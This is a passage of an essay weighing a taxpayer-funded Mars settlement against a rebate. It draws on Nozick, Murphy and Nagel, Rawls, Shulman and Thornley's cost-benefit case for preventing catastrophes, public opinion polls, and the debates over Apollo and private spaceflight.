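Weatherson uses a case about self-interest in which Bob could stop at an art gallery on his way home. Bob knows the art is beautiful and that he won't enjoy it, but he thinks there is a small chance that seeing beautiful things makes a life better even without enjoyment. He supposedly gives up nothing by going in, yet he seems to make no mistake by walking past. Weatherson concludes that doubts about what is good for us don't give us reasons to act, and that moral doubts don't either. MacAskill and his co-authors reply that Bob does give something up, since he could spend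 an hour in the gallery on something he enjoys instead. They think that if two equally easy routes led home and only one passed great architecture, he should take that one.

They also point out that people often can't tell which kind of doubt they have. An official might be unsure whether a life spent in Martian tunnels would be worth living. The doubt could be about how the settlers would feel, or about whether pleasant feelings are enough to make a confined life good. Harman and Weatherson would let only the doubt about the settlers' feelings affect the decision. The official would therefore have to work out which doubt they had before knowing whether to take it into account, and it seems implausible that a $100 billion decision should depend on that.

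## What may a government do with taxpayers' money?

Politicians who promise to "return" money to taxpayers imply that it still belongs to the taxpayers. If it does, the good that a Martian city might do is not enough to justify a government spending the money on it. Taxpayers' ownership of the money would also explain why someone might prefer a refund for taxpayers to an equal cheque for everyone, even though the refund does less good in total.

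### Whose money is it?

Robert Nozick defended a strong version of this claim in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that people own whatever they acquired fairly, or received from a rightful owner who chose to give or sell it. In his best-known example, a million basketball fans each pay an extra 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain ends up far richer than the fans, but they were entitled to their quarters and chose to hand them over, so Nozick thinks nobody can complain. He concluded that "taxation of earnings from labor is on a par with forced labor", and that governments may do little more than enforce contracts and protect people from violence, theft and fraud.

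On this view, a settlement programme would be wrong even if it were likely to save humanity, and so would many cheaper safeguards. In 2011 the law professor Sasha Volokh accepted that it would be wrong to tax people to stop an asteroid, because an asteroid, unlike a burglar, violates nobody's rights. Most people will find that hard to believe. In a milder version, taxpayers have a strong claim to their money, but a serious enough danger can override it. This version would allow asteroid defence but might still forbid a Martian city that would probably fail.

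The prior claim also determines who should get the money. In 2022 the top 1% of American taxpayers paid about 40% of federal income tax and the bottom half paid 3%. If the government returned $100 billion in those proportions, each taxpayer in the top 1% would get about $26,000 and each taxpayer in the bottom half about $39. An equal cheque for $294 would therefore mostly transfer money from richer people to poorer ones, and Nozick would object to it for the same reason he would object to the settlement.

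Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel reject Nozick's starting point in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002). Hardly anyone could earn a modern salary without a government to protect property and enforce contracts, and a government can't do that without taxes. They conclude that pre-tax income is only a step in a calculation, and that people never owned all of it. People rightfully own whatever a just system of laws, including tax laws, leaves them with. On this view, the right use of the $100 billion is the one that belongs in a just system, and knowing who paid the tax doesn't settle which use that is.

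A critic can agree that incomes depend on the state and still think that work gives people a claim to what they earn. Freedom of speech also depends on police protection, but it isn't a gift from the government. The argument shows that nobody can own all of their pre-tax income, since somebody has to pay for the courts, but not that the government may spend the rest on whatever does the most good.

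### Who is left out?

People who pay no income tax have no share in an income tax refund, but many of them pay payroll and sales taxes, so even by Nozick's reasoning they have some claim to a refund of taxes in general. Murphy and Nagel give them a fuller claim, because they hold that a system of property must be fair to everyone who lives under it, whether or not they earn anything.

Future people are harder to fit into either account because they can't vote and own nothing yet. But the government would have to borrow to send out cheques, and later taxpayers would owe the interest. Such a rebate gives present residents new money rather than returning their own, and the government will collect it from other people, some of whom are now children or not yet born. Nozick's own principles count against this, because nobody asked those people to give up part of their earnings.

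The burden is smaller than the debt, since some later Americans will inherit the bonds and receive the interest. Borrowing for a settlement programme would impose the same debt. Governments often defend borrowing for bridges and dams by arguing that later taxpayers will use them, but that argument applies to a settlement only if it succeeds, and perhaps only for the people who would not otherwise have been born.

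John Rawls proposed a principle for such cases, the just savings principle, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own wealth, talents or generation. In the later version of his argument, they would choose a rate of saving that they could want every earlier generation to have followed. These savings can include knowledge and culture as well as machines and buildings, and poor generations may save less than rich ones. Rawls thought that once a society has firmly established just institutions, it need only preserve them, and its net saving could fall to zero.

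Rawls's principle gives future people a limited claim on today's budget. It concerns the conditions in which they will live and assumes that they will exist. A government that followed it could pay for vaccines and asteroid telescopes, because a global disaster could destroy the institutions it has a duty to preserve. It would have less reason to fill the Solar System with people. Frédéric Gaspart and Axel Gosseries went further in 2007, arguing that a society that has reached Rawls's second stage should not save more than it inherited, because the extra could have gone to its own poorest members. Their argument would favour a payment to poor households over a space settlement, unless the settlement were needed to preserve just institutions.

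### Preventing catastrophes without longtermism

A government can also justify paying to prevent disasters because this benefits the taxpayers who fund it. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis supports spending far more on prevention than the United States now does, even if the analysis gives no weight to future generations.

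They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the next hundred years, they take from Toby Ord a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. (Ord's much lower figure of 0.1% for nuclear war, given earlier, is the chance that it would permanently destroy humanity's potential.) If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is

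1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 17%,

or about 1.85% a decade. With fewer than nine billion people in the world, each person would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in the catastrophe. An average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, which Shulman and Thornley put at about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They propose a decade of spending on protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, AI safety research and measures to prevent nuclear war. The most expensive item is a network to look for new diseases in rivers and wastewater, which would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. The total is about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion.

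Suppose the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of dying falls by about 0.055 points, so across 330 million people it saves

0.00055 × 330,000,000 = 181,500

American lives on average. At $7 million per statistical life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, these are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Even at a 7% discount rate, the benefit is worth

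$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion,

or 1.6 times the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share alone, $517 billion, exceeds the cost.

The benefits are more than 20 times the cost with the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic.

If results were proportional to spending, $100 billion would save about 45,000 American lives. Discounting at 7% reduces that to the equivalent of 23,000 today, still more than twice the 10,000 that the rebate would save. Worldwide, the full package would save five million lives on average, at $80,000 each. That is very cheap by the standards of American regulation, though mosquito nets save lives for about a twentieth of that.

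### How good are the estimates?

The assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest number in the calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that fit our present evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This argument restates the estimate more vividly but adds no evidence for it.

Whether a reduction of 0.1 points is modest depends on how large the risk is. On Ord's figures, the package would need to remove only about 5% of the decade's risk. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 9% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 1% chance of extinction from any cause by then. The chance of losing five billion people should lie between the two, or between 0.13% and 1.2% a decade. The package would then have to remove between 8% and 78% of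 the risk. Few people would expect it to remove 78%, the share required if the risk is at the low end of that range.

The case for pandemic spending is stronger, because it doesn't depend on forecasting something that has never happened. One estimate put the total cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another pandemic as bad by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures would cost. Such pandemics have happened roughly once a century, so this would mean removing about a fifth of the risk.

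Ord, commenting on a draft, doubted that the argument would secure enough funding. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, and he thought its government valued a statistical life at about a fifth as much, so the package would be worth only a twenty-fifth as much to Britain alone. Even a benefit-cost ratio of 20 would then fall to 0.8. He also noted that a government can fund only parts of a package. If the whole package only just passes a cost-benefit test, its less effective parts probably fail. Cost-benefit analysts also usually frown on large spending based on guesses.

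Thornley replied that the main calculation was deliberately cautious and each part might pass with more reasonable assumptions. Smaller countries could share the cost. He also said that a speculative but unbiased estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. That is true, but people who want more spending on a danger may produce biased estimates of it, so officials have reason to ask for independent ones.

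### What a democracy will accept

If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, even a tiny cut in extinction risk could justify enormous sacrifices today. Shulman and Thornley think a government that acted on this premise would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for safety. It might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that pose only a slight risk, or keep underground colonies cut off from the outside world. Voters would not put up with this for long, so Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it.

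They also argue that it would add little safety, because much of the best work on AI and pandemics already passes an ordinary cost-benefit test and later measures have less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys humanity's future, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance lowers the overall risk by half a percentage point. A detection network that then halves the second chance lowers it by only another quarter of a point.

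Ord objected to the word "unacceptable" and thought "infeasible" would be more accurate. He argued that voters elect representatives partly to use their own judgement, and that people admire leaders who acted on moral grounds before the public agreed with them, as some did over slavery. Thornley answered that politicians may argue for future generations as much as they like, but he considers it wrong, as well as impractical, for a government to spend far more than citizens are willing to pay when the sums are large.

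Ord also argued that caring about the far future doesn't have to lead to extreme demands, because a longtermist can accept limits on what governments may force people to give up. In *The Precipice*, he suggested that the world should spend more on protecting its future than on ice cream, and perhaps eventually 1% of its income. Thornley replied that a government can't work out from such views how much safety it should get for each billion dollars. He is right, but a legislature can set a budget without a formula, as it does for national parks.

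A $100 billion settlement programme would not be an extreme demand, since Congress spent more than twice as much on Apollo in today's money. The democratic objection applies to the reasoning behind the programme if the same reasoning would also justify each further $100 billion.

### Five dollars a year

A refuge would save only a small fraction of the people alive when disaster came, so cost-benefit analysis doesn't seem to justify funding one. Shulman and Thornley call refuges "pure longtermist goods", things that do little for the present generation but improve humanity's long-term prospects. They think governments should fund such goods up to citizens' altruistic willingness to pay, the amount people would give to uphold their moral commitments, apart from any benefit to themselves. If Americans would give an average of $5 each per year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year,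 enough for about three refuges at the $500 million each assumed earlier.

One precedent for counting such payments is the Department of Justice's assessment of rules on access for disabled people, which considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. The usual objection is that people who care about others' benefits also care about others' costs, so counting only the benefits leads everyone to pay too much. Shulman and Thornley answer that future people won't have to pay for today's refuges, but future people would pay part of the bill if the government borrowed the money.

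Shulman and Thornley don't assess settlements beyond Earth, but a settlement on Mars fits their definition of a pure longtermist good. Its present-day benefits would be very small even if it worked. Suppose a million Americans lived in a finished city there that protected them completely from the 1% risk above. It would save about 10,000 of them per decade if living on Mars didn't otherwise raise their risk of dying. But living there would almost certainly raise that risk by more than a percentage point per decade, which would cancel the gain.

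The programme would therefore depend on altruism. At $1.65 billion a year, it would take 61 years to raise $100 billion, and refuges on Earth would get nothing in the meantime. To raise it in ten years, each resident would have to be willing to give about $29 a year. That is not much more than the $23 per resident that NASA already spends on human exploration. But people may support astronauts out of national pride or curiosity, and nobody has shown that they would pay this much for the survival of the species. The $5 is also only an illustration. A government using this test would have to measure the real figure, but when people are asked how much they would give, their answers hardly change with how much good the money would do.

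### What people want from space

Americans like space exploration, but few put settlement first. Global Strategy Group's *The Next Frontier* (2026) surveyed 1,000 voters. About two-thirds supported government funding for space, but only 18% thought the government spent too little on it, while 22% thought it spent too much. Asked to choose, 58% said the country should focus on problems on Earth before investing heavily in space. *How the American Public Really Feels About the Booming Space Economy* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports that making humanity multi-planetary came last among the reasons for investing. The cost to taxpayers was a major concern for 62%, and the same share worried that the benefits would go mainly to the wealthy.

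Support for going to Mars varies greatly with the question asked. Ipsos' *Americans express pride in U.S. space program* (2026) and a YouGov poll, both from April, found majorities in favour. But Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Views of Space*, based on a 2023 survey of more than 10,000 adults, found that very few gave it top priority.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, April 2026 | Is it important for the US to land astronauts on Mars? | 59% yes, compared with 90% for monitoring climate, weather and disasters |
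| YouGov, April 2026 | Should the US send astronauts to Mars? | 52% in favour, 19% against, 29% unsure |
| YouGov, April 2026 | Is a colony on the Moon a good idea? | 26% good, 35% bad, 39% unsure |
| Pew Research Center, 2023 | Should sending astronauts to Mars be a top priority for NASA? | 11% yes, compared with 60% for monitoring asteroids |

These answers are compatible, since someone can think a Mars landing is important and still care more about asteroids. The two April polls took place during the Artemis II flight around the Moon, when enthusiasm may have been unusually high. Landing astronauts is also a much smaller undertaking than settlement, and the only question in the table about a colony got more opposition than support. If the government counts what supporters would pay for a colony, it should subtract what opponents would pay to prevent it.

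Support for spending more was strongest when pollsters mentioned rival countries. In the Global Strategy Group survey, 76% agreed that the United States must not let China or Russia overtake it in space, even if that means spending more. A programme motivated by rivalry might end when the rivalry does, but a self-sustaining city would need support for many decades.

### Do people think extinction is uniquely bad?

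Support for a settlement as insurance also depends on whether people think extinction is much worse than a disaster that humanity survives. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a question adapted from Derek Parfit. Participants compared a world with no catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe kills 80% of people, and one in which it kills everybody. Those who ranked the three in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. People who choose the difference between the second and third consider extinction uniquely bad.

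In a British sample, only 23% of participants considered human extinction uniquely bad. The share was 50% in a group who were first reminded that humanity could recover from a catastrophe smaller than extinction and go on to have a long future. It rose to 77% when participants read that the future would be better than today in every conceivable way. Among Americans, the figures were 19%, 39% and 67%.

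The answers also depend on whether the catastrophe kills people. When it sterilized people instead, 47% of the British participants considered extinction uniquely bad. This suggests that people asked about a deadly disaster think mainly of the victims. A refuge or a settlement does very little for those victims, so a voter who hears that it will "save humanity" may expect a different benefit from the one it offers.

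Shulman and Thornley take the experiments as a sign that longtermists could persuade the public to pay more, but newer evidence makes that less likely. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 63% of Americans asked about extinction risk alone agreed that reducing it should be society's very highest priority. When a different group ranked it against seven other goals, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

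In surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the typical American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% to become the top priority. The researchers first asked some participants how likely a disaster threatening a city of a million people would have to be to become the top priority. This halved the threshold they later gave for extinction, but didn't change how they ranked extinction against other causes. A 15-minute lesson in expected value didn't change the ranking either. People can apparently accept the argument for prevention without wanting to move money from hospitals to pay for it. Persuasion over many years might work better, as it did for environmentalism.

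### The argument over Apollo

Americans have had this dispute before. On the eve of the Apollo 11 launch in July 1969, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led poor families and a mule-drawn wagon to the Kennedy Space Center. They were protesting that the country was spending billions on the Moon while some Americans went hungry. NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, met them and said he would not launch the rocket if staying on the ground would end poverty.

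In 1970 Sister Mary Jucunda, a nun working in Zambia, asked the NASA scientist Ernst Stuhlinger how he could propose a voyage to Mars while children were starving. He replied with the story of a German count who gave much of his income to the poor but also supported a man who ground lenses. The townspeople wanted all the money to go to plague victims, but the lenses led to the microscope, which did more to fight disease than the count's charity could have. Stuhlinger added that Congress votes money for particular purposes, so money cut from NASA's budget would not automatically go toward feeding people.

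The story shows that research can help poor people more than direct aid, but it leaves out every patron whose project failed. It also supports research in general better than it supports a city on Mars. His point about budgets was a fair reply to critics of NASA, but it doesn't apply when the government is choosing between a settlement and cheques to taxpayers, because the alternative use of the money is then part of the decision.

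The public agreed with the protesters more than people now remember. Scientific American notes that Americans in the 1960s ranked problems such as pollution and poverty above landing on the Moon. Reason's *The Case for Space Billionaires* reports that in 1962 only 22% saw a "great and urgent" need to get there, though three-quarters now say the effort was worth it. A government can therefore carry out a large space programme without much public enthusiasm and win approval afterwards. But Apollo succeeded in eight years, whereas voters would probably judge a settlement programme long before anyone knew whether it had worked.

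### What changes when the money is private?

In March 2021 Senator Bernie Sanders complained that Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos owned more wealth than the bottom 40% of Americans. In a tweet quoted in Jacobin's *We Don’t Need Elon Musk to Explore the Solar System* (2021), Musk answered that he was accumulating resources to "make life multiplanetary & extend the light of consciousness to the stars". Sanders replied that space travel was an exciting idea, but that the country should first tax the rich more and make sure children had enough to eat.

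The two men disagreed more about who should decide how to use the money than about space. Musk has said that at least 99% of the economy should go to solving problems on Earth and perhaps 1% or less to extending life beyond it. One percent of the American economy is about $300 billion a year, roughly 12 times NASA's budget.

Nozick would not object to how Musk spends his fortune if he earned it fairly. Murphy and Nagel would first ask whether a just tax system would have left him with so much. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that if the public may spend billions of tax dollars on space, rich people may spend their own money on it, and that taxing them more would not guarantee better use of the money. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, supports Musk's goal of a multi-planetary humanity but argues that only the public sector is likely to sustain a project that could take millennia.

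Private funding resolves the complaint that taxpayers are paying for something they don't want, because they keep their $294 and investors lose most of the money if the project fails. The opportunity cost remains, since the engineers who build the city could have done other work and the same money could have bought mosquito nets. Private funding also gives the public less say. In the Global Strategy Group survey, 41% wanted government and companies to lead space exploration as equal partners, 34% preferred mostly government and only 13% mostly companies. But 43% told YouGov that private companies and individuals should be able to take people into space on their own rockets, while 33% said space travel should be left to governments.

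Some of the money behind private spaceflight is public. SpaceX grew partly on contracts from NASA and the Pentagon, and Bernie Sanders has objected to giving Jeff Bezos's company billions in public money for a Moon lander. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. If a private American colony ran out of food or contaminated a site that might hold Martian life, the American government would have to deal with the consequences, even if voters had never agreed to the colony.
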